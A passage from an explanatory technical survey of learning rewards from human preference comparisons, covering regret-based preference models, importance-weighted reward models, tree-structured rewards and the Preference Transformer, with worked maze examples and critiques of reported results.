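| AntMaze | 26 | 20 | 39 | 24 | 50 | 49 |
| Locomotion | 80 | 62 | 86 | 71 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 77 | 73 | 73 | 69 | 78 | 75 |

The first two models do worse with human labels than with scripted ones on every group of tasks, so a method that works with a script may work less well with people. But these results are averages, and the standard model's whole loss on locomotion comes from the hopper. On one hopper data set its score fell from 63 to 12, with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs, while the walker did about as well with either kind of label. The comparison also favors the script, because the benchmark scores agents by the same task reward that the script uses to compute its answers.

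More importantly, none of the disagreements requires unequal weights to explain it. If the script's reward had included a large enough penalty for lying upside down, the script could have rejected the flipped ant while still weighting every step equally. The ant's direction matters because an ant facing the goal is in a better position to earn reward after the clip ends, even if it hasn't earned any yet. A sum of the rewards inside the clip leaves that out.

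### Judging decisions instead of rewards

This is the starting point of the *regret* model, in which Knox and colleagues assume that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write V\*(*s*) for the return that a perfect agent could expect from state *s* onwards, and Q\*(*s*, *a*) for what it could expect if it first took action *a*. The difference between them is the *advantage* of the action:

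$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the probability of a preference follows the usual formula:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1)\right]\right)}.$$

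If nothing in the task is random, the sum simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[\hat R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right],$$

where the return uses the true rewards. The formula compares what was possible at the start with what the agent collected plus what is still possible at the end.

Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the plain formula predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, for two wasted steps and two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip, which seems much more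 believable.

Knox and colleagues also describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that stops just before the crash. In a second clip, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before anything bad happens, but the second ranks higher when the clips are compared by regret.

To find out which formula fits people better, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, coins added 1 dollar, and roadblocks subtracted 1. Each worker played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

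On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for the plain sum and 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret typically gave a probability of roughly 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the sum and 50% for guessing. Regret predicted the answers better than the sum did, but neither formula predicts a single answer well.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers looked at pairs with the same difference between the two returns, so the plain formula made the same prediction for all of them. People were evidently taking the future into account, because they still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position than it had started in, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

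When trained on only about 18 to 90 human preferences, agents using the regret model also reached near-optimal behaviour more often than agents using the plain sum. With several hundred preferences or more, both kinds of agent reached it. The researchers had gathered some of the data purely to help the plain sum, because agents using the plain sum did worse without that data than acting at random.

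The regret model is demanding because annotators have to recognise good play. It also assumes that people judge the decision and ignore luck, so that buying a lottery ticket is a bad move even when the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they choose. Their workers had just learned the value of everything on the grid, and Kim's annotators had instructions about direction and falling. Someone seeing a robot for the first time may have little idea of what the best possible behaviour would be.

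### What does a step's score mean under regret?

The regret model counts every step equally, as the plain sum of rewards does, but it adds up regret instead of reward. Evidence that people depart from the plain sum therefore does not by itself show that a few moments decide their judgement.

The three-frame maze from the previous section shows why. In clip A, the agent steps from a junction to a key worth 1 and then walks on. In clip B, it skips the key, continues down the corridor and hits a wall, which gives a reward of −0.5. If we ignore the attention weights from that section, each move has the following reward and advantage.

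| Move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: junction to key | 1 | 0 |
| A: key to corridor | 0 | 0 |
| B: junction to corridor | 0 | −1 |
| B: corridor to wall | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total for A | 1 | 0 |
| Total for B | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Clip A leads by 1.5 in both columns, so both formulas predict that 82% of people will choose it, but the most important move differs between them. If the scores are rewards, it is the move that reaches the key. If they are advantages, it is the move in clip B where the agent walked past the key, and nothing in clip A stands out because the agent did everything right there.

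The advantage column is the reward column after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. This is why comparing complete games that start from the same point can't distinguish the two, at least when nothing is random. Knox and colleagues note the same special case, in which their formula reduces to the ordinary one.

An agent trained on exact advantages would still behave well, since the best action in every state scores 0 and everything else scores less. But a researcher who took the scores to show what people value would be misled, because a large negative score would mark a mistake, even in a state that was neither good nor bad in itself. A method that learns importance weights on top of rewards could also give the junction a large weight to make up for the missing advantage, which would make it look as though people had focused on the junction.

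### Learning from whole segments

PAWS, the 2026 method that the previous section introduced, accepts the regret model and gives up on judging single steps. Taranovic and colleagues train a network to predict advantages from comparisons, then use only the sum over a segment, A(σ). The weight that decides how strongly the policy copies a segment is

$$w(\sigma)\propto\exp\left(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right),$$

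where λ is a positive constant. These weights belong to whole segments, so they are not importance weights in the sense of the previous section.

The constant λ controls how much more weight higher-scoring segments get. If one segment scores 2 more than another, it counts about 7.4 times as much when λ is 1 but only about 1.6 times as much when λ is 4. The researchers choose how many segments should effectively contribute, rather than setting λ by hand. They calculate this number by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For example, four equal weights give 4, while one weight of 1 and three of 0 give 1. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, they set this number to 10% of the data.

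The most useful result comes from testing this procedure against one that applies the same kind of learned advantages to one step at a time. The single-step advantages were evidently a poor guide for training policies. Across ten Meta-World tasks with 500 comparisons, policies trained on whole segments succeeded 78% of the time, while those trained on single steps succeeded 67% of the time with a simple network and 63% with a transformer. With 50 comparisons, the figures were 51–52% for whole segments and 40–44% for single steps.

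The researchers also checked how closely each policy's ranking of the actions within a segment matched an expert policy's. The rank correlation was 0.22 for training on segments and 0.05 for training on steps, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the lever-pulling task, training on segments gave a correlation of −0.26, yet PAWS succeeded more than half the time, so an agent can apparently do a task reasonably well even when it ranks its actions poorly.

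Two features of the experiment favour PAWS. The scripted teacher preferred segments whose actions an expert policy was more likely to take. This amounts to ranking segments by advantage, so the labels match the model of preference that PAWS assumes. The recordings also came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for individual steps to work better if good and bad actions alternate within a segment, and they suggest adding learned ones in future work.

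Ten human annotators also compared 50 pairs each for two tasks. In the door-opening task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, against 77% for the Preference Transformer. In the button-pressing task, their success rates were within a couple of percentage points. Two easy tasks are limited evidence, but the human results at least agree with the others.

### How long should a clip be?

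If the trouble comes from spreading one answer over many steps, an obvious remedy is to show shorter segments, because an answer about a one-step segment applies only to that step. Taranovic and colleagues tested the effect of segment length. Training on single steps lost most of its performance as segments grew from 1 step to about 16, and performance stayed low for longer segments. Training on whole segments was much more stable.

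A script produced those labels, however, and it can judge one step as easily as 64. Single steps are harder for people to judge, because one frame of a moving ant doesn't show where it is going. Taranovic and colleagues say that one-step segments give people too little context. Kim and colleagues used three-second segments of 100 steps, which are long enough to show a direction or a fall, but each answer then depends on 100 scores.

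Shortening clips only after the reward model has learned doesn't help either. When PAWS trained its advantage network on 64-step clips and then used shorter clips to train the policy, success fell from 78% at 64 steps to 76% at 32, 70% at 16 and 64% at 8.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, go to the other extreme and correct a hand-written reward using preferences between whole trajectories. They chose whole trajectories because a wrong assumption about how people judge does less harm there. In the maze, for example, a complete game leaves no future to imagine, so a person who adds up rewards and a person who looks for mistakes give the same answers. A program supplied the answers in their experiments, so they didn't test whether people can keep a whole trajectory in mind. Kahneman found that people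 ignored most of what happened in long episodes.

Comparing whole trajectories also cannot show at which step the reward arrived, as the previous section described. Comparing short clips can, but only if we already know how people judge them. Suppose annotators prefer a clip that ends just in front of the key to a clip of plain corridor. If they add up rewards, the square in front of the key must be rewarding in itself. If they judge by regret, the square may carry no reward, and they prefer the clip because of where the agent is going.

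## How can reward and state importance be learned together?

If some states matter more than others, a model could try to learn which ones from the same comparisons that teach it the reward. Zhang and Kashima built such a model to pick out states worth showing when explaining a reward model, which is not quite the same goal as working out what an annotator was thinking. People often explain a reward model by showing how it responds to a few example states. In a maze, a state picked at random probably lies on the way to a dead end, so an explanation based on it reveals little about the task.

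They assumed that only a few states in a long sequence decide a preference. In the Atari game BeamRider, where the player flies a spaceship and shoots at enemies, these would be the states with enemies, and the open space in between would hardly matter.

### A vector, a weight and a reward

The model begins with an *encoder*, *f*ₑ, which turns a state into a vector, meaning a list of *d* numbers. For Atari images, the encoder is a neural network of the kind used for pictures, and for robots it is a few ordinary network layers. A second network, *f*_w, takes this vector and produces one number, the importance weight of the state. The weighted vectors of all the states add up to one vector for the whole segment:

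$$f_c(\sigma)=\sum_{s\in\sigma} f_w(f_e(s))\,f_e(s).$$

A *reward vector* θ, which the model also learns, then turns this sum into a return. The calculation multiplies each number in θ by the matching number in the segment's vector and adds up the results:

$$G(\sigma)=\theta^\top f_c(\sigma).$$

The two returns go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. Applied to one state, the same calculation gives the reward on which the agent trains:

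$$R(s)=f_w(f_e(s))\;\theta^\top f_e(s).$$

For example, suppose the vectors in the maze with the key and the wall have only two entries and θ is (1, −1).

| State | Vector | Weight | θ applied to the vector | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Key | (3, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Wall | (1, 3) | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

Clip A (corridor, key, corridor) has a return of 1 and clip B (corridor, corridor, wall) has a return of −1, so the model again predicts that 88% of people will choose A.

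*f*_w can produce negative weights, so Zhang and Kashima measure a state's importance by the absolute value of its weight. The weight's sign doesn't show whether the state is good or bad. For example, a weight of −0.5 on a state for which θ gives −2 produces a reward of +1.

The official summary of Guoxi Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Human Guidance* (2023), describes the weighting network as an attention mechanism inside the reward function, which is a loose use of the term. The network processes one state at a time, so a state gets the same weight whatever happens before or after it in a clip, and the network cannot represent anything like the peak-end rule. The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, computes its weights from the rest of the segment.

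The return *G* is the sum of *R*(*s*) over the states in the segment, and every *R*(*s*) counts equally, so an ordinary reward model with a large enough network could make exactly the same predictions. Splitting the reward into a weight and a vector therefore doesn't change what the model can express. Any difference between the two models has to come from training, in particular from two penalties on the weights.

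### Two penalties on the weights

Write *w*(*s*) for the weight of a state and *M* for the number of labelled pairs. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2,$$

where *L*_ce is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the pairs, and

$$L_1=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\;\sum_{s}|w(s)|,\qquad L_2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\;\sum_{t}\big(w(s_t)-w(s_{t+1})\big)^2.$$

In both penalties, the inner sum covers the two segments of a pair. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

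The first penalty increases with every weight, so a state keeps a sizeable weight only if that improves the predictions enough to offset the added penalty. In the maze, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 in A and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 in B, so *L*₁ is 1.4.

The second penalty, *L*₂, grows with the squared difference in weight between neighbouring states. Zhang and Kashima added it because important events usually take several steps. An enemy ship in BeamRider, for example, takes a while to approach, and *L*₁ treats each frame of the approach separately. Suppose five frames in a row have weights of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. They add 1 to *L*₁ and 2 to *L*₂. Spreading the same total evenly over the middle three frames leaves *L*₁ at 1 but cuts *L*₂ to about 0.22. The penalty therefore favours blurring a sudden event over its neighbours, which may partly explain why Zhang and Kashima found that their model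 was vague about when events began. They mention other ways to penalise the jumps, such as using the absolute difference instead of its square, and recommend choosing by experiment.

They tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for each λ, used 10% of the comparisons to choose among them, and then trained the final model on all the comparisons. The choice of λ determines how few states end up with large weights, but the comparisons can test only how well the model predicts preferences, because they don't record which states should have large weights.

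### Raising the penalties gradually

In preliminary experiments, training with both penalties at full strength from the start gave almost every state a weight near zero. A new network has small random parameters, so the state weights begin close to zero, and Zhang and Kashima suspect that the penalties then keep them there.

The gradients make this explanation plausible. For a state in the preferred clip, a small increase in its weight lowers the cross-entropy loss at the rate

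$$(1-P)\;\theta^\top f_e(s),$$

where *P* is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The first penalty works against this at the constant rate λ₁. Suppose λ₁ is 0.1. At the start of training, *P* is about 0.5 and θ applied to the key's vector might give 0.1. The comparison then favours a larger weight at a rate of 0.05, which is too weak to overcome the penalty, and the weight shrinks to zero. The same happens the other way round, because the gradient for θ contains the weights as a factor. With the weights at zero, θ learns nothing either, and the model is stuck.

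Zhang and Kashima therefore start with small values of λ₁ and λ₂ and raise them linearly to their final values. At first, the weak penalties let the model learn whatever explains the comparisons. By the time the penalties reach full strength, θ applied to the key's vector might give 2, as in the table. With *P* at 0.88, the comparison now pushes the key's weight up at a rate of 0.24, more than twice the penalty. A corridor frame for which θ gives close to zero gets almost no upward push, so its weight shrinks.

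The final weights therefore depend on the order of events in training as well as on the loss. A state is kept through the later pruning only if it proves useful early, while the penalty on weights is small.

### The recordings and the simulated annotator

Zhang and Kashima tested the method offline on 17 datasets. Eight came from D4RL and cover four simulated bodies (a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant), each at two skill levels, "medium" and "expert". The other nine came from a collection of recorded Atari play and cover BeamRider, Enduro, Hero, Pong, Seaquest, Alien, Boxing, Assault and BattleZone. They masked the score on the Atari screens so that the reward model couldn't use it.

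They drew 250 trajectories at random from each data set and cut three 60-step segments from each trajectory. They then picked 5,000 pairs from these 750 segments, which is a lot of comparisons for 45,000 frames. Each segment appeared in about 13 pairs on average.

A program, not a person, labelled the pairs. It added up the true rewards in each segment, put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and drew three labels per pair from the resulting probabilities. This simulated annotator sometimes prefers the worse segment, as a person would, but it weighs every step equally, so there is no human pattern of attention for the method to discover. A frame affects the label only through its true reward. In a game where most frames earn nothing, only the few that earn points can affect the label, which is close to what Zhang and Kashima assumed, whereas in a task that gives a small reward at every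 step, nearly every frame affects it.

### How well the agents performed

Zhang and Kashima compared their method with the standard equal-sum reward model and with T-REX, which learns from a ranking of whole trajectories. For each data set, they trained separate agents on each of the three rewards, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with standard errors.

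| Data set | Zhang and Kashima | Equal-sum model | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,438 ± 797 | 4,681 ± 950 | 305 ± 129 |
| Enduro | 915 ± 167 | 628 ± 136 | 57 ± 32 |
| Hero | 4,398 ± 2,046 | 1,044 ± 543 | 770 ± 422 |
| Pong | −19.86 ± 0.71 | −19.89 ± 1.03 | −20.88 ± 0.04 |
| Seaquest | 108 ± 49 | 156 ± 34 | 51 ± 26 |
| Alien | 164 ± 67 | 166 ± 33 | 317 ± 77 |
| Boxing | 21 ± 14 | −9 ± 5 | −8 ± 3 |
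| Assault | 133 ± 57 | 84 ± 44 | 127 ± 89 |
| BattleZone | 4,727 ± 1,733 | 4,175 ± 859 | 4,195 ± 1,655 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,589 ± 127 | 1,730 ± 17 | 1,731 ± 41 |
| Hopper, expert | 3,604 ± 8 | 3,515 ± 38 | 3,578 ± 26 |
| Walker, medium | 3,404 ± 55 | 3,426 ± 60 | 3,270 ± 42 |
| Walker, expert | 4,964 ± 6 | 4,971 ± 8 | 3,978 ± 893 |
| Ant, medium | 3,111 ± 116 | 3,287 ± 112 | 3,441 ± 169 |
| Ant, expert | 5,208 ± 104 | 4,952 ± 172 | 4,942 ± 155 |
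| Half-cheetah, medium | 5,374 ± 29 | 5,124 ± 17 | 5,247 ± 11 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 11,300 ± 148 | 11,252 ± 176 | 11,493 ± 21 |

Zhang and Kashima count nine data sets on which their method beats the equal-sum model, but by average return it does so on ten. They leave out expert half-cheetah, where their method beats the equal-sum model but loses to T-REX. The nine they list are the data sets on which their method beats both, which is probably why they omit the tenth.

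Many of these wins mean little. In Pong, where a game ends at 21 points, all three methods had returns near −20. They lost almost every game, typically by about 21 to 1, and the winning margin between methods was only three hundredths of a point. In Hero, the average is four times the equal-sum model's, but its standard error is 2,046 over five runs, so a few lucky runs could account for much of it. Only three of the 17 gaps to the equal-sum model are more than twice their combined standard error. All three favour Zhang and Kashima (Boxing, the expert hopper and the medium half-cheetah), and only the half-cheetah result is far beyond the noise.

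Zhang and Kashima also didn't compare their results on simulated bodies with results from a constant reward, even though agents can do well on many D4RL recordings with one.

Zhang and Kashima say that their method provides explanations without a significant loss of performance on most of the data sets. The table is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that learning the weights makes agents better.

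### Trouble with dense rewards

Zhang and Kashima report that their method fell noticeably behind the equal-sum model on four data sets: Seaquest, the medium hopper, the expert walker and the medium ant. They suggest that the method may do worse when rewards are *dense*, meaning that the agent receives a reward at nearly every step, and that the assumption that only a few states are critical may then need revision.

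Suppose a running robot earns 0.5 per step in one clip and 0.4 per step in another. Over 60 steps, the first clip leads by 6, and no single frame is responsible. The penalties still favour attributing the whole difference to a few frames. An agent trained on the product of weight and reward then receives almost nothing at the pruned frames, even though running fast was worth something there too.

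The table supports this diagnosis less strongly than the reasoning does. The expert walker's deficit is only 7 points out of nearly 5,000, and the method did well on the half-cheetah, which also earns reward for moving forward at each step. Seaquest doesn't fit the description very well either, since its score goes up only at particular events. Showing that the problem is real would require an experiment that varies only how dense the rewards are.

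### Does a large weight mean a large contribution?

Zhang and Kashima write that states with larger absolute weights are more important for the segment's vector and its return. Two objections follow from the formulas, but nobody has published them as experimental findings.

The first concerns what happens after the weighting. In the maze, θ is (1, −1) and the corridor's vector is (1, 1), so the corridor's reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If we raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.9, its weighted reward is still 0.9 × 0 = 0. The larger weight changes the segment's vector only in a direction to which θ assigns zero reward, so both returns and every prediction stay the same. But the corridor now has the largest weight in the maze, and a researcher who ranked the states by weight would put it ahead of the key.

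Training does work against this. A state that contributes nothing to the return gets no support from the comparisons, so the first penalty should shrink its weight. If the network could set each weight separately, and if *L*₁ were the only penalty, the problem would disappear. However, the second penalty ties each weight to its neighbours. Take a frame that contributes nothing but sits between two frames with weights of 1.15, and suppose that the two penalties are equally strong. The cheapest weight *w* for the middle frame minimises

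$$w+2\,(1.15-w)^2,$$

and the answer is 0.9. Similar-looking frames also tend to get similar weights from a neural network, whether or not they contribute equally. So a heavily weighted state may simply be close in time, or in appearance, to one that matters.

Ranking states by the absolute value of *R*(*s*) would measure their contribution directly. Zhang and Kashima compared this ranking with the ranking by weight by removing highly ranked states from expert demonstrations, and removing the states with the highest weights did more damage. This suggests that the weights contain some information about the task that the rewards lack, but it is not evidence that the weights measure influence on a preference.

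The second objection is about scale. Dividing every weight in the maze by ten and multiplying θ by ten leaves all the rewards and predictions the same, as the general ambiguity between weight and reward implies. But the penalties apply only to the weights, so with λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.1, the loss on the pair A and B changes as follows.

| | Cross-entropy | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
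| Original weights, θ = (1, −1) | 0.127 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Weights ÷ 10, θ = (10, −10) | 0.127 | 0.14 | 0.0048 | 0.14 |

Dividing by a hundred would lower the loss further, and so would dividing by any larger number. As written, the loss therefore has no minimum with non-zero weights. Both penalties can be made arbitrarily small without making any prediction worse, so they don't force the model to distinguish important states from unimportant ones.

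Training stops after a limited number of steps, so it would get only part of the way. How selective the weights are then depends on the learning rate, the schedule for raising the penalties and when training ends. Zhang and Kashima's paper mentions no limit on the size of θ. If their code penalises large parameters throughout the network, as much deep learning code does, the objection mostly no longer applies. A limit on θ alone wouldn't be enough, because the encoder could produce longer vectors instead.

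Dividing all weights by the same number doesn't change their order, so a researcher can still pick out the top few states. The objection matters more for claims about absolute size. On all 17 data sets, at least the middle half of the weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and Zhang and Kashima take this as confirmation that the first penalty selects states. But in the rescaled maze, even the key has a weight of only 0.05, which is within that range. A better check would be the share of the total weight in the top tenth of states, because rescaling doesn't change it.

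### Rewards in the form of a tree

Another way to understand a reward model is to build one that people can read from the start. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) restricts the reward to a binary tree. Each branching point tests whether one measurement, such as the distance to a goal, is at or above a threshold. These tests sort states into *leaves*, and all states in the same leaf get the same reward. To compute a trajectory's return, the number of steps spent in each leaf is multiplied by that leaf's reward, and the results are added up. There is no separate weight, so neither objection above applies.

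Finding the best tree directly would take far too much computation, so Bewley and Lecue proceed in stages. They first use the comparisons to estimate one overall score for each trajectory. Next they need to divide that score among the steps, and since they can't know which steps earned it, they divide it equally. With *N*ₓᵢ for the number of steps that trajectory *i* spends in leaf *x*, μᵢ for its score and *T* for its length, the reward of the leaf is

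$$r_x=\frac{\sum_i N_{xi}\,\mu_i/T}{\sum_i N_{xi}}.$$

A leaf's reward is the average share of its steps. If clip A in the maze has a score of 3 and clip B has a score of 0, each step in A gets a share of 1 and each step in B gets 0. The key's reward is therefore 1 and the wall's is 0. The corridor appears twice in each clip, so its reward is 0.5. The tree is no better than a neural network at identifying whether the annotator liked the key or disliked the wall.

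The algorithm grows the tree by repeatedly splitting a leaf, choosing the split that makes the shares within each new leaf most alike. It then removes branches and keeps the tree that best balances small size with a good fit to the comparisons.

Bewley and Lecue tried this on four small tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, or about an hour of a person's time. In two tasks, agents trained on labels from a scripted teacher did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, and in the other two they did slightly worse. Agents trained on comparisons from 62 people learned to balance a pendulum and land a spacecraft, but failed in a maze with food and lava and in a driving task.

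Because the learned reward is a readable tree, anyone can find the branch that caused the driving failure. The car had to reach a randomly placed goal, but it always started facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The tree correctly rewarded getting close to the goal, but it also penalised the car for leaving a narrow band around its starting height on the map. One late run scored in the top 10% by the learned reward, although the car had driven straight ahead with the goal behind it. In the maze, most recordings that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the tree gave a large reward to the whole upper third and the agent had no reason to continue to the food.

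Bewley and Lecue call this *causal confusion*: the model rewards something that merely accompanies success. They blame it on unbalanced recordings and on dividing the credit equally. Comparing the agent's new behaviour as it learns can help. In one spacecraft run, a single person's early answers produced a reward for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending faster than a certain speed, and landings became softer.

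None of the trees learned from people's answers split on an action. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but it somewhat supports Zhang and Kashima's decision to leave actions out of the reward.

Zhang and Kashima reject trees because they say trees don't scale to complex tasks with many measurements. While their article was awaiting publication, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues published evidence against this in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022). They changed the splitting rule so that each new branch directly reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and regrew the tree from scratch after every update because early mistakes had tended to persist. They describe their trees, which had about 20 leaves, as broadly competitive with neural networks on three tasks in which one simulated aircraft manoeuvres around another. They kept the equal division of credit, which had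 proved more robust than several more sophisticated schemes.

Zhang and Kashima have a point about Atari, though. The aircraft trees use meaningful measurements chosen in advance, whereas a game screen has thousands of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel explains very little. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) explores a compromise that replaces the yes-or-no questions with gradual ones, so that training can adjust the whole tree at once, as it does with a neural network.

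## Can attention weights show which moments decided a preference?

Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer processes the whole clip before it assigns a weight to any step, so a fall can get a large weight in an uneventful clip and a small one in a clip that contains something worse. The weights come from *attention*, a calculation that sets how much a neural network uses each part of its input. Despite the name, attention doesn't measure where a person looked.

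### From a clip to a score

The first part of the model is a causal transformer. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and "causal" means that the output for a step can depend only on that step and earlier ones. For each step *t*, the transformer produces a vector **x**ₜ that summarises the clip so far. In the maze clip where the agent picks up a key and walks on (corridor, key, corridor), the two corridor frames look the same, but their vectors can differ because only the second comes after the key.

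A second layer, the preference attention layer, calculates three things from each **x**ₜ. One is a single number, the reward r̂ₜ. The others are two vectors, **q**ₜ and **k**ₜ, which determine the attention between steps. For any two steps *i* and *t*, the layer multiplies the matching entries of **q**ᵢ and **k**ₜ and adds up the results. It then turns these numbers into shares:

$$a_{it}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_{t'})}.$$

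The share *a*ᵢₜ is the attention that step *i* pays to step *t*, which may come earlier or later in the clip. Each step uses its shares to average the rewards of all *H* steps, and the score of the clip is the average of these averages:

$$\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}a_{it}\,\hat r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}a_{it}.$$

The importance weight of a step is therefore the average attention it receives from all steps in the clip, including itself. The weights are positive because exponentials are positive. They add up to 1 because the shares of attention that each step *i* gives also do.

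Suppose that, for the first corridor frame, the three products are 0, 1.25 and −0.69. Their exponentials are about 1, 3.5 and 0.5, which gives shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With made-up numbers for the other two frames, the whole calculation looks like this:

| | Corridor | Key | Corridor after the key | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the first corridor frame | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
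| Attention from the key frame | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Attention from the last corridor frame | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| **Weight (average of the column)** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| **Reward** | 0 | 2 | 1 | |

The clip with the key scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.5. If the clip that ends at the wall has rewards of 0, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, it scores −0.5. The difference is 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula again predicts that 88% of people will choose the clip with the key.

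As in Zhang and Kashima's model, a large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Multiplying the weight by the reward doesn't measure the contribution here either. Suppose we subtract 2 from every reward in both clips. The weights add up to 1, so both scores fall by 2 and the prediction stays at 88%. But the key now has a reward of 0, so its weight times its reward is 0 too, while the first corridor frame has a product of −0.4. A better measure is how much the score *S* changes if we drop a step and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again:

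$$S-S_{\text{without }t}=\frac{w_t\,(\hat r_t-S)}{1-w_t}.$$

Removing the key from the clip lowers the score by 1.17, wherever we set the zero point of the reward scale, while removing the first corridor frame raises it by 0.375. Removing a step whose reward equals the clip's score doesn't change the score, however large the step's weight.

### Training the agent without the weights

Kim and colleagues use the weights only to predict preferences. To train the agent, they feed the model the latest 100 steps and use r̂ₜ for the current step as the agent's reward. The agent then maximises the unweighted sum of these rewards, whereas Zhang and Kashima's agent trains on the product of weight and reward.

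So the agent can pursue behaviour that the model predicts people will like less. A third clip with a reward of 1.2 at every step would score 1.2, so the model would predict that 57% of people will prefer the clip with the key, which scores 1.5. But the third clip's rewards add up to 3.6, while those of the clip with the key add up to only 3, so the agent would choose the third clip.

Using the weights in training would not be simple, because they depend on the rest of the clip, including steps that haven't happened yet when an agent is acting live. A recording includes the later steps, but a step's weight would still change with where the clip starts and ends. Kim and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest using the weights to choose more informative questions or to stabilise training. In their experiments, the weights could affect the agent only by changing which rewards the model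 learned.

Another mismatch is that the reward depends on what happened earlier, but the agent sees only the current state. In the example, the corridor is worth 0 before the key and 1 after it, and an agent that sees only its position can't tell which applies. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) call this combination theoretically inconsistent in *Inverse Preference Learning*. Kim and colleagues tried giving the agent the previous step's predicted reward as a hint about the past. Its average score fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on the locomotion tasks. They think the scores fell because the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen for agents without that extra input.

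### How well it worked with human labels

Kim and colleagues made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per data set, usually in ten minutes or less. They tested their model against the standard reward, which is *Markovian* (it depends only on the current state and action), and against an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step. Every result is an average over eight runs.

Agents trained with the Preference Transformer averaged 49 on AntMaze, more than double the average for either of the other two methods, while agents trained on the true reward reached 59. The Preference Transformer's lead over the other two methods was smaller on locomotion and smallest on robot-arm manipulation.

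Results varied a lot around the averages. On one medium-sized maze the LSTM scored 63 and the Preference Transformer 70, but on another they scored 20 and 65. On the hardest maze the Preference Transformer scored only 20, less than half the score achieved with the true reward. Its locomotion gain came entirely from the hopper, because the LSTM did slightly better on both walker data sets. On manipulation, its lead over the Markovian reward was less than two points, smaller than the typical spread between runs.

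Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to train a hopper to do double backflips, which an agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn. They explain that the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. That is a good argument for a reward with memory, but such a reward doesn't require unequal weights.

### Multiple-instance learning

The LSTM in these comparisons comes from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022). In multiple-instance learning, data come in "bags", and only the bags have labels. For example, a doctor may mark a tissue sample as cancerous without marking the cancerous cells. Early and colleagues treat a trajectory as a bag, its steps as the contents and its return as the label.

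Their method learns from scores instead of comparisons. The model predicts a reward for each step, adds the rewards up, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared difference between this total and the score. Each reward can depend on a hidden state, which the LSTM updates at every step:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

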